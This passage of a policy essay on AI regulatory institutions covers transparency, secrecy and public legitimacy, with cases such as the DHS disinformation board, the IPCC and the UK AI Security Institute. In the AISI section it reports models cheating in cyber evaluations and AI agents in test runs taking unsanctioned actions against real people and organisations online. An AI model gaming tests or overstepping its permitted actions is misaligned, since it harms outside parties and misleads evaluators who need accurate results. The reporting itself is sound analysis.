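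The draft also had no way to improve over time. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and the bill would override state laws, so states could not fill the gap. Calvin thought the bill would probably make it harder than it is today to get a court order against a dangerous model. But Hashim found its rules on security and automated AI research better than those in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

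Anthropic had good reason to want judges involved after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought the company was more afraid of rules being enforced against itself than of the government failing to enforce them against everyone. Review by a court that does not defer to officials is a strong defence against a vindictive one. Anthropic combined such review with self-certified evaluators and a freeze on state law, which mainly protect developers.

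The reaction also shows that a weak proposal can still be called a power grab. Tech Times UK reported that some critics called the draft autocratic and said it let technology companies choose an acceptable number of deaths. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said afterwards that the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### A treaty that disclaims authority

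The World Health Organization (WHO) has tried to answer a similar accusation by stating in a treaty what it may not do. Its member states adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after three years of negotiations during which opponents claimed that it would let the organisation impose lockdowns. Under one clause, nothing in the agreement gives the WHO's staff or its head authority to direct or change a country's laws, or to order a country to ban travellers, require vaccinations or impose a lockdown.

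In the committee vote, 124 countries supported the agreement, none opposed it and 11 abstained. The clause probably helped, because governments could point to it when voters had heard that their country was surrendering its independence. But it was one of many compromises, and some governments had also bargained hard over money, vaccines and the sharing of pathogen samples. Italy abstained despite the clause, citing national sovereignty.

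The United States had already begun to leave the WHO and had stopped negotiating. In July 2025 it rejected a related set of rules, the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, arguing that they would weaken American sovereignty and could let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. The WHO replied that it had no such power, and the regulations recognise each country's sovereign right to make its own health laws.

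This rejection is an imperfect test of the clause, because the United States was rejecting a different document. Still, the regulations contained a similar assurance, and it had not persuaded the American government, which distrusted the organisation as a whole and so had little reason to trust what it said about its own limits. The clause may have helped keep the support of willing countries, but it could not bring back the United States, which had decided to leave.

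The clause took little away from the WHO because the WHO had little coercive power to begin with. An international AI body that only writes reports could accept a similar clause without losing anything, but the clause would prevent a body meant to stop countries from training dangerous models from doing its job.

### The case for strength and the case for restraint

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a strong new expert agency. They argue that the practical alternative is informal White House control, as with the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. They cite two legal scholars who consider such control less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, also thinks the public interest needs more protection than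 the labs will provide on their own.

This is a persuasive argument for putting powers into law, but the agency Ramzanali and Lenhart describe would also promote competition and protect personal data. Each extra task would attract more lobbyists and give officials another way to reward or punish a company. Antitrust and privacy regulators could do that work separately.

Koonin's *Regulating AI Development* (2026) gives one of the main arguments for a minimal regulator. He thinks governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, and already do, but that traditional tools work less well on frontier development because it is global, and a country can block only its own developers. Howell's *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026) also stresses the industries that use AI, and says frontier developers can't manage all the risks alone. Londono's *The New Congress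 Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) adds a political reason for restraint, since a strict bill would probably face a presidential veto.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that regulating uses of AI can be as burdensome as regulating models, and often more so, since thousands of businesses may have to comply. Regulating uses is also a poor defence against a model that escapes from a laboratory before anyone has used it.

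The two camps agree on more than it appears from their slogans. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is cautious about new rules and thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, but he would support security requirements for training, reports of serious incidents inside labs, and real access for independent evaluators. He doubts that anyone can enforce a ban on self-improving AI without first defining it. A regulator with strong powers over a few well-defined dangers would address much of his objection and give supporters of a strong agency most of what they want for frontier safety.

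The remaining disagreement is largely about probabilities. Suppose a two-month pause costs a developer $200 million and would prevent a disaster costing $50 billion, if one were coming. The pause is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 0.4 per cent. Someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent will want a regulator that can act quickly, while someone who puts it at 0.01 per cent will consider such a regulator an expensive nuisance, even before counting the risk that officials abuse the power. If the regulator could determine within two weeks whether a disaster was coming, at a cost of $50 million, the break-even chance would fall to 0.1 per cent. Faster testing would make a strong power easier to justify to people who are only slightly worried.

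## Transparency

Faster tests will reassure worried outsiders only if they believe the results, which they usually have to take on trust. An AI safety institution can reduce the trust it needs by publishing more of what it does. But people who demand transparency often don't specify what they want to see, and each kind of record helps with a different suspicion.

### What an institution can publish

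| Record | Suspicion an outsider can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Funding, with any conditions | A company or donor is buying friendly decisions | Officials' hopes of a later job |
| Meetings with companies and campaigners | Someone outside the institution wrote the rule | Conversations that nobody logs |
| Evidence | Officials exaggerated the danger | Evidence that nobody looked for |
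| Votes and dissents | One group of members always wins | Deals made before the vote |
| Reasons for decisions | Officials punished a critic or favoured a friend | Motives that nobody would write down |
| Test results | The testers are harder on some companies than on others | Whether the test measures anything useful |
| Errors | The institution hides its failures | Mistakes that nobody noticed |

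Some of these records are much more useful together. For example, anyone comparing drafts of SB 53 to test Sacks's charge against Anthropic would also need a public record of the company's meetings with legislators.

A partial record can mislead even if everything in it is true. Suppose an institute tests ten models from each of two companies, and three from each company fail. If it publishes all three of one company's failures and only one of the other's, readers will think the first company is three times as careless. A founder who lets the institution choose what to release has therefore given up very little control. A legal duty to publish every result by a fixed date is better evidence of good faith, because it would hinder someone who wanted to favour a company.

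### The Disinformation Governance Board

In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made a new board public before explaining its mandate. On 27 April a congresswoman asked the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, what his department was doing about false information in Spanish. He mentioned that it had just set up a "misinformation disinformation governance board", but said little about the board's purpose. *What exactly will new DHS 'Disinformation Governance Board' do?* (Ramirez Uribe and Cercone, 2022) describes the announcement as seemingly unplanned.

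The accusation of censorship spread the next day. Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter, wrote "This is messed up", and conservatives began comparing the board to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984*, according to CyberScoop's *Backlash to DHS Disinformation Governance Board grows, fueled in part by misinformation*. Senator Josh Hawley had already demanded that the board be dissolved, in a letter his office announced in *Hawley Slams Biden Administration's 'Disinformation Governance Board,' Demands It Be Dissolved* (2022). Representative Andrew Garbarino, the lead Republican overseeing the department's cybersecurity agency, complained that Congress had received no details.

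In a fact sheet published on 2 May, DHS (2022) called the board an "internal working group" without operational authority, set up to protect free speech and privacy in work the department was already doing. It also promised quarterly reports to Congress. Three days later Virginia's attorney general, Miyares (2022), accused the department of combining "McCarthyite speech policing" with the secrecy of the Star Chamber, and nineteen other Republican attorneys general joined him in threatening legal action.

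On 18 May, three weeks after the announcement, Mayorkas paused the board and its director, Nina Jankowicz, resigned. PBS NewsHour's *The Department of Homeland Security pauses disinformation board amid free speech questions* (2022) reports that the board had never met. An advisory council then recommended dropping it, and the department did so on 24 August (HSToday), 119 days after the announcement.

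The department could have explained itself much earlier, because it already had the documents that Senators Grassley and Hawley (2022) obtained from whistleblowers and released in June. These documents include a September 2021 memo in which two senior officials proposed the board, and a charter that the senators date to February 2022, two months before the announcement.

Publishing these papers at the time would have disproved at least one false claim, that DHS had rushed to create the board because Musk was buying Twitter, since the memo predated his bid by seven months. Early publication would also have given Garbarino the details he wanted, and it might have reassured people who were open to persuasion. Jeff Kosseff, a law professor, told CyberScoop that he did not believe in a censorship plot, but he still wanted a plain explanation of what the board would do. He and others also disliked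 the name because "governance" suggests authority.

But the papers would have raised new suspicions. The memo listed false claims about vaccines, masks and American elections as examples of the problem, while the department was telling the public that it was concerned with foreign threats. The board's mandate also grew between the memo and the charter. Under the memo, the board would not coordinate operations and its role "would not be prescriptive". Under the charter, the department's agencies still ran their own operations, but the board would coordinate their efforts and decide disputes by majority vote, and its members had to make sure their agencies followed its decisions. The board would also be the department's point of contact with private companies. Draft notes for an official's off-the-record meeting with Twitter suggested inviting the company to exchange analysis on domestic extremism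 and migration. It is not clear from the notes whether the meeting took place.

Herb Lin, a disinformation researcher at Stanford, thought that twenty times as much information would not have mattered in the end. He was probably right about the most committed opponents. Hawley demanded abolition before a fact sheet was available, and Republicans on two House committees called the board "a political tool to be wielded by the party in control". No document could have settled that fear about future officials. But civil liberties groups opposed the board too. Protect Democracy (2022) and two other organisations criticised it in a letter in early May and later welcomed the advice to drop it. Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union said that the department had not made a compelling case for having the board. Earlier publication might have given it a fairer hearing, but I doubt it would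 have survived.

### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is far more open about how it reaches its conclusions. Its scientists summarise existing research in reports that go through several rounds of review by outside experts and governments. When a report is finished, the panel publishes the earlier drafts, every review comment and the authors' replies, so critics can check whether an objection was ignored.

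One part of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 assessment warned that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date that came from a campaign group's report and had no scientific basis. Critics used the published review comments to show that reviewers had queried the passage and the authors had failed to fix it. The comments let people trace this serious mistake but had not prevented it, and it attracted little attention until late 2009.

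In March 2010 the United Nations and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. That August the council's committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported that the panel's assessments had been successful overall. It recommended stronger management, a policy on conflicts of interest, clearer rules for using sources that had not been peer-reviewed, and a more consistent way of describing uncertainty.

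The committee also thought the authors had more comments than they could handle. The 2007 assessment had received over 90,000. It suggested that review editors pick out the most important objections, which the authors would have to answer in detail, while minor points would get a short reply or none.

The panel adopted many of the reforms in 2010 and 2011, including a conflict-of-interest policy, a procedure for correcting errors and an executive committee. The reviewers had wanted outsiders on that committee, but the panel did not include any. The panel also continued to receive large numbers of comments. Its 2021 report on the physical science drew 78,007, and spending two minutes on each comment and its reply would take about 2,600 hours.

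An AI testing body could copy the IPCC's practice of publishing review comments and its procedure for handling errors. Copying its timetable would be a mistake, since an IPCC report takes years and a new model may be out of date within months.

### What the British institute publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a good deal, although it has no legal duty to test anything. Its blog includes evaluations of named models, descriptions of methods, free testing software, announcements of partnerships with companies, and warnings about its own measurements. In July 2026, for example, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

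AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which AISI staff had not deliberately planted a way in. Both of the OpenAI models in the title broke in on every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

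The institute also disclosed facts that make the result less alarming. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Critics who suspect the institute of exaggerating danger to gain power can use these facts to argue for a milder reading. They can't easily repeat the test, because they would need the same network and versions of the models that the public can't get. The test also doesn't show whether OpenAI's models are more dangerous than its competitors', which the institute expects to test later.

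AISI's most impressive disclosure was about its own failure. On 28 July 2026 staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It disclosed the episode in its *Incident Report* and a 35-page technical account. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access but had not explicitly told them what was forbidden there. In October the institute described its new security measures and published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

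Disclosing the incident is fairly good evidence of candour, because an institution that wanted only to look competent would have been tempted to keep quiet. The evidence would be stronger if the people affected could not have exposed the incident anyway. Disclosure can also be read as advertising, and some commentators wondered whether such incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products.

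Much of the institute's relationship with the companies is harder to see. Companies give it access to their models voluntarily, as Shepparton News notes, so a company that dislikes what the institute publishes can give it less access next time. When the institute set out its approach in February 2024, it said it would keep details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and would publish only selected results. Readers can therefore see the evaluations on its blog but can't tell how many others it has done. They usually can't find out what the testers told a company before a model's release, or whether the company took their advice.

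The institute could fix part of this without revealing secrets by entering every test in a register when the test begins, and publishing the entry once the model is on sale or after six months, whichever comes first. If a result never appeared, people could at least ask why.

### The American centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published less about American models than its early work suggested it would. Under its original name, it and the British institute released evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later. After the name change, the report that drew the most attention was one from September 2025, which found the Chinese company DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly reported that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, trailed the leading American models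 in cyber capability.

These findings may well be correct, but the commerce secretary has asked the centre to defend American companies abroad, so foreign readers have reason to want equally detailed reports on the American models it tests. The lack of transparency about decisions is a larger problem. The June 2026 executive order provides for classified benchmarks, and if ARI is right that the administration has been holding back models on unspecified criteria, outsiders cannot compare its decisions. The British institute withholds more than a sceptic would like, but this matters less because it has no power to block a model.

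### What has to stay secret

A testing body can't publish everything it finds. If it discovers that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the transcript is itself dangerous. A detailed account of a cyberattack helps attackers until someone fixes the flaw. Publishing the test questions would let developers train their models to pass.

Companies have trade secrets, such as how they train their models. They would share less with a voluntary institute that published these secrets, and one that could compel disclosure would in effect be giving each company's work to its competitors. Publishing a test based on classified intelligence about a foreign weapons programme might also reveal how the government learned of the programme.

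An official who has blocked a model on political grounds could also use any of these reasons as an excuse. Any official who gives one should have to state which kind of harm publication would cause, and someone outside the official's office should be able to check that claim.

An outside reviewer with security clearance could inspect material that the institution cannot publish. Members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, for example, can read secret files on surveillance. In 2014 the board published a detailed account of how surveillance under Section 702 worked, much of which had been secret. The public still has to trust the reviewers, and the reviewers need protection from removal. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum.

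Delayed release also helps. An institute could publish the details of a software flaw 90 days after telling the developer, by which time there should be a fix. Publication should be automatic, because officials who can extend a delay will often find a reason to. To show that nobody has rewritten the report during the delay, the institute could publish a cryptographic hash of it on the first day. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one word of the file produces a different code.

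If a finding will stay dangerous, the institute can publish its method and verdict but withhold the details. It might report (the figures here are invented) that a model raised novices' success on a planning test from 20 to 45 per cent, that the limit was 30 per cent, and that two teams got similar results. Readers could then see that the institute had applied a rule, and check whether it treated the next model the same way.

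Biologists have found it difficult to publish results while withholding dangerous details. In December 2011 an American biosecurity board recommended that two journals publish the conclusions of experiments on making bird flu spread between mammals, but leave out the methods. Health officials and other scientists needed the methods, and nobody had a workable way to send them only to those people. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both in full. AI testers have an easier task, since the people who most need the details are the developer and a few government agencies.

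### How openness fails

Too much disclosure can hide information. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued that American agencies must consider everything people send them, but senders have no reason to be brief. She called this "filter failure". Companies with many lawyers and engineers can keep up with the volume and add to it, but most public-interest groups cannot, so eventually only the industry follows the argument. Wagner called the result "information capture", which can happen without anyone hiding a document or bribing an official.

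An AI developer could do the same to a testing body by sending it millions of lines of test logs. The climate reviewers' remedy would suit this case. The developer would have to state its main claims in a few pages, with the evidence for each, and the testers would publish a short answer to the most serious objections. The full record should stay available, because the author of a summary can leave out anything awkward.

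Publication can also drive decisions into private talks. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 made American commissions hold most of their deliberations in public. Many commissioners responded by voting on paper, sending their staff to negotiate, or talking in groups too small to count as a meeting. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee became less willing to voice disagreement in meetings after the committee agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts with a five-year delay. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found more conformity too, but they also found that less experienced members came better prepared, and they judged the overall effect to be positive.

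An AI board could reasonably keep its discussions private and publish its votes, its reasons and any signed dissents. It should also log contacts with companies from the start, because companies exert much of their influence early. Wagner and two colleagues studied 90 American rules on toxic air pollution and found that, before the agency proposed a rule, industry had about 170 times as many informal contacts with it as public-interest groups did. They could count the contacts only because the agency had kept records.

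Opponents will also quote published material selectively. In their letter about the disinformation board, Grassley and Hawley quoted several lines from the 2021 memo but left out one that was awkward for their case, the advice that DHS should not try to be "an all-purpose arbiter of truth". The department's fact sheet had also been vague. It said that the board would help coordinate work with "external stakeholders" but not that these included private companies. The senators attached the documents to their letter, so readers could check both accounts.

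Most people won't spend an hour reading a full report, so an institution has to write sentences that are hard to misuse when quoted alone. "GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts" is true, but it will be widely quoted without the paragraph that explains the test conditions. "With its safeguards off and nobody defending the network, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in every time" is harder to misuse because it includes those conditions, though an opponent can still quote only half of it.

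## What makes people accept an institution

A report that is hard to misquote may still not persuade the public to accept the institution that wrote it. Researchers usually study perceived legitimacy by asking people how much confidence they have in an institution, or which of two hypothetical institutions they prefer. The answers can show whether safeguards that should reassure people actually do.

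### Four explanations

The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people accept an authority when they think it treats them fairly, even if its decision goes against them. He based this on interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and the courts. But people who lose may decide afterwards that the procedure was unfair, which makes it hard to separate their view of the procedure from their view of the result.

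The political scientist Fritz Scharpf argued that the European Union could justify its authority either by letting people take part or by solving their problems. He stressed the second, which he called output legitimacy. His argument was normative, but other researchers later turned it into a claim about what makes people believe an institution is legitimate. An AI regulator might struggle to gain acceptance through good results, because nobody sees the disasters it prevents.

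People may also accept decisions simply because they like them. Peter Esaiasson and three colleagues concluded from many experiments that getting the outcome one wanted matters much more than any procedure a democratic government can offer. If they are right, someone who loses access to a favourite AI model will probably resent the regulator however fair its hearing was.

The remaining explanation is that people copy the opinion of a politician or group they trust, which saves them the trouble of studying an institution themselves. Political scientists call such an opinion a cue.

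### What people want from AI rules

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

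People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong. These figures include many pairs in which both proposals had the same aim or the same author. Without those pairs, people would have chosen the safety proposal about 61 per cent of the time and the government's proposal about 53 per cent.

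The aim of the rules therefore seems to have mattered more than who wrote them, which is surprising if people mainly fear a power grab. But the survey offered only governments and technology firms as rule-makers, so someone who distrusted both had no good option. A Gallup poll from spring 2025 suggests that the lack of an independent option matters, since more Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems than wanted the government or the companies to do it.

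People in Britain, China, Germany and the United States preferred government to technology firms, but Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. For AI at work, the average respondent favoured neither. China was the only country where people preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans had no clear preference between the two.

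Lundgren and Tallberg found that people on the left and right wanted much the same design, and that trust in government did not predict support for regulation. This is encouraging, but they ran the survey nine months before many American conservatives began calling AI safety a Democratic plot, and opinions may have divided since then.

American polls from 2025 also found agreement across parties. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose to keep the rules, including 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never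 be developed. That figure includes both people who want a pause and people who want a permanent ban, and few people would object to requiring proof of safety.

None of these questions described a particular regulator. Someone could want strict rules and still refuse to have them enforced by the president's appointee or a board that Anthropic helped choose.

### Openness, participation and power

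Most of the evidence about particular features comes from research on international organisations. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a late 2016 survey of about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. The researchers told some people one good thing about the United Nations or the International Monetary Fund (IMF), such as that it met in public or responded to crises on time, and told a control group nothing.

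Six kinds of good news about the organisation all raised confidence in it, by between 0.256 and 0.528 points on a scale from 0 to 10. News of efficient decision-making added 0.460 points and news of openness added 0.425. News that every country had an equal say added the least. The main weakness is that the control group heard nothing, so part of the increase may have come from hearing any pleasant sentence about the organisation.

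But the effect of positive statements varied by institution. Five of the six kinds of news had a clear effect for the IMF, two for the UN's work on security, and none for its work on climate change. People may demand more of powerful bodies, and the IMF has much more authority than the UN has over the climate. If so, safeguards would do more to win acceptance for an agency that can block AI models than for a panel that writes reports. However, Dellmuth and colleagues also suggest that people may have known less about the IMF, so new information influenced them more.

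*Communication about Authority and Purpose* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) describes an experiment that compared good features with bad ones. In May 2019, 2,048 Americans and 2,044 Germans saw four pairs of imaginary international organisations, which differed in six ways, and rated their confidence in each organisation from 1 to 9. The table gives the change in confidence for five of the features, with a rough equivalent of each for an AI institution.

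| Change in the description | United States | Germany | Rough equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making becomes public instead of confidential | +0.46 | +0.46 | Publishing votes and reasons |
| Citizens have a say, instead of only powerful countries | +0.55 | +0.63 | A citizens' panel with real influence |
| Decisions benefit all countries equally | +0.32 | +0.37 | Rules that do not favour incumbents |
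| It solves most important problems instead of few | +0.29 | +0.39 | Tests that catch dangerous models |
| It has extensive power instead of limited power | −0.22 | −0.18 | Power to block a release |

The sixth feature was the organisation's purpose, which could matter as much as its design. Compared with an organisation that kept the peace, Americans had 0.31 points less confidence in one that fought climate change, and Germans had 0.40 points less in one that promoted free trade. Predicted confidence among Americans rose from about 4.3 for the least popular combination of features to about 6 for the most popular, and the increase in Germany was similar.

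These results are somewhat encouraging for founders who want a strong regulator. Extensive power lowered confidence in an organisation by less than openness raised it, and moving from limited to "some" power did not lower it. If the effects add up, Americans would have more confidence in an open organisation with extensive power than in a secretive one with limited power. Dellmuth and Tallberg also cite an earlier experiment by Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi on environmental bodies, in which majority voting and automatic enforcement had no significant effect on perceived legitimacy.

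Giving citizens a say had the largest effect in both countries, though the experiment did not specify what form that would take. Micha Germann, Sofie Marien and Lala Muradova tested citizens' panels more directly in a survey experiment in Ireland. People saw decision-making as more legitimate when a panel took part than when politicians decided alone. Ireland had already used citizens' assemblies before its referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion, so panels might have a smaller effect in countries without that experience.

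Procedure also seems to matter apart from results. Democratic Audit's *Why it's not just about the outcome* (2018) describes an experiment on imaginary commissions for local projects. Researchers varied whether elected representatives, local government delegates or independent experts sat on the commission, how open it was, what it could do without further approval, and how far it overspent. People cared about democratic procedures whatever the outcome. *Public opinion and international organizations*, a review by Dellmuth and Tallberg (2025), describes experiments on air pollution in which Bernauer and colleagues found that information about the quality of outcomes also affected support for international cooperation.

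### When openness helps less

Telling people that an institution is open may have a different effect from letting them watch it work. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that officials could make people more willing to accept a closed-door decision by carefully explaining their reasons afterwards. Letting people see the whole discussion worked better than explaining the decision only if they saw respectful, rational argument. The published version, *When does transparency generate legitimacy*, tested openness with short fictional accounts of decisions in schools and concluded that the effects of openness are hard to predict.

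This supports letting an AI board keep its discussions private if it publishes its votes and reasons. But decisions about a school are much less serious than decisions about a possible pandemic. De Fine Licht (2014) argues in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* that transparency helps less when a decision weighs human life or well-being against other goods. An AI regulator might have to explain why it accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance of many deaths to avoid delaying a useful medical model. Many people would find that calculation offensive even if they could not suggest a better one. The regulator should still publish the calculation, because the public has a right to know what risks officials accept on its behalf, but it should not expect this to make it more popular.

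### From international bodies to AI regulators

The direction of these effects probably carries over to AI better than their size does. Someone who dislikes an international organisation with extensive power over member countries may be defending national independence, which a domestic AI agency does not threaten. But a domestic agency could take away a product that people use every day, and no participant in these experiments faced a loss like that.

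The closest comparison with a national regulator may be the US Federal Reserve, which Allen and Sahasrabuddhe studied in two survey experiments summarised in Dellmuth and Tallberg's review. Information about the Federal Reserve's procedures affected how far people trusted it but not whether they supported its policies, while information about its performance affected support for its policies but not trust. Tyler and Scharpf could therefore both be partly right. A fair hearing might persuade people that an AI regulator is honest, but they might still oppose its decision to block a model.

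In an experiment by Arias and Hulvey, also covered in the review, people in Brazil and France saw the UN as less legitimate when they learned that China held leading positions in it. American leadership had a weaker negative effect. A regulator might lose legitimacy in the same way if an AI company's former executives held leading positions in it, though distrust of a foreign power may not predict distrust of a company.

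These experiments did not vary expiry dates, protection from dismissal or sources of funding. There are reasonable arguments that a sunset clause would reassure the public, but none of these experiments tested that. The Gujarat experiment measured how honest the auditors were, not whether anyone trusted them more.

### Praise and criticism

*Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2020) tested how praise and criticism affect whether people see an institution as legitimate. In January 2015, almost 10,000 people in Britain, Germany and the United States answered questions about organisations such as the UN and the World Trade Organization (WTO). Some first read praise or criticism of the organisation from civil society groups, their own government or the organisation itself, about either how democratic it was or how well it solved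 problems.

Praise from civil society groups raised confidence in organisations by 0.356 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Praising themselves did not significantly raise confidence in them, but admitting faults lowered it. This suggests that Britain's AI Security Institute may have lost public trust by publishing an account of its own testing failures, even though a careful observer might trust it more. However, the admissions in the experiment were sweeping, such as being "highly undemocratic", and a report that also explains how the institution fixed a problem may do less harm.

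The experiment is only weak evidence that criticism is more powerful than praise, though it has a reputation for showing this. On average, criticism lowered confidence by 0.277 points and praise raised it by nearly as much, 0.240. The statistical test appears to compare a negative number with a positive one, so it shows that the two effects go in opposite directions, not that criticism has the larger one. When the speaker was a government or a civil society group, praise had the larger effect. Criticism may still be more powerful in general, since other studies in the 2025 review find that it is.

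Messages also changed people's views of the IMF, the UN and the WTO more often than their views of the EU or NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, according to Dellmuth and Tallberg's 2021 correction to the article. Many people had probably made up their minds about the EU and NAFTA, which had been argued over politically for years. Most people have no settled view of a new AI regulator, so whoever describes it first may have an unusually large influence. This plausibly happened to the US Disinformation Governance Board, whose opponents described it to the public before the Department of Homeland Security did.

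Cues from political parties can have larger effects than design features. *Communication by Domestic Elites* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) reports a survey about NATO and the UN of about 2,000 people each in Germany and the United States. Some respondents read the main arguments on each side of a dispute over NATO's funding and which party took each side. American Democrats who read that their party supported the current arrangements rated their confidence in NATO about 0.9 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale than Democrats who read only basic facts. The same approach, applied to a dispute about refugees, raised Democrats' confidence in the UN by about 0.5 points.

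These figures probably overstate the influence of the party itself, because respondents also read arguments that the control group did not. There were few effects among Republicans and hardly any in Germany, where the parties were less divided. A cue from a party leader is therefore most likely to matter when the parties already disagree sharply, and American parties may be moving toward such disagreement on AI.

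Tone can matter as well as content. Brutger, Clark and Zvobgo found that angry language about leaving the WTO lowered support for the organisation, whatever the speaker's argument. Xu, Küssau and colleagues (2025), in *Political Elites and Attitudes Toward International Organizations in the Trump Era*, used survey data from the 2020 American election and found a "Trump effect" on opinions of the World Health Organization, the UN and NATO. But their study was not an experiment, and some of Trump's supporters may have disliked these organisations before he attacked them.

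An institution's supporters can limit the damage from criticism by answering it. In Zvobgo's study of the International Criminal Court, described in the 2025 review, Americans who heard competing arguments ended up with more moderate views than those who heard only one side. The review also reports that people in Brazil, Germany and the United States moved towards what they believed other people thought, especially when they believed others shared a negative view. A campaign that convinces people that everyone distrusts an AI regulator could therefore create some of that distrust.

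### If nobody reads the charter

A sceptic could accept all these results and still doubt that design matters much to public opinion, because researchers tell people about each feature and then ask for a reaction. Outside an experiment, most people would never learn whether an AI regulator had an expiry date. Dellmuth and Tallberg themselves assume, in the *Conclusion* to their 2023 book, that people tend to know little about politics and rely on shortcuts.

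A study by Koru and Mutz gives the sceptic some good evidence. They interviewed the same Americans five times and found that people's opinions of international organisations were stable but rarely distinguished one organisation from another. They also asked about invented organisations, which Republicans thought were more liberal when described as international rather than national, whatever the organisations supposedly did. The word "safety" might now have a similar effect on some conservatives. If so, the British and American institutes' change of name could matter more to them than a new appeals procedure.

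A safeguard may do little for public confidence if few people hear about it. Suppose publishing its decisions raises confidence in an AI regulator by 0.46 points among people who know about it, but only 5 per cent of the public finds out. Average confidence rises by about 0.02 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. If a party leader's endorsement reaches 60 per cent of the party's supporters and raises their confidence by 0.5 points, the average among all the party's supporters rises by 0.3 points. The shares of people reached are invented, but the endorsement would still have the larger effect unless news of the safeguard spread very widely.

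Safeguards may still affect public opinion by influencing what critics can say about the institution and whether someone like Vandenberg endorses it. Judges and journalists could have a similar influence, for example when a court rules that an agency followed its own rules and newspapers report the ruling.

The existing experiments can't show how often this happens. In the 2015 study, everyone who read praise or criticism also read a reason for it, so it couldn't test whether the reason had any effect beyond that of the speaker's name. In the experiments on design, people learned about the institution's features but didn't hear any politician attack it.

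A better experiment would vary both the agency's safeguards and what politicians say about it. Researchers could describe an AI agency with the power to block models, and tell half the participants that this power expires after five years unless Congress renews it. Half of each group would also read that a politician they trust had called the agency a power grab. If the expiry date raised confidence by 0.4 points among people who had not read the attack but by only 0.05 among those who had, the sceptic would be largely right. If it raised confidence equally in both groups, safeguards would be worth advertising even during a hostile campaign.

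Researchers should run the same test on legislators and their advisers, who are more likely to know what is in a charter. The tone of a debate may still influence them, however. Brutger and colleagues found that angry language about the WTO lowered support for it among both policymakers and the public.
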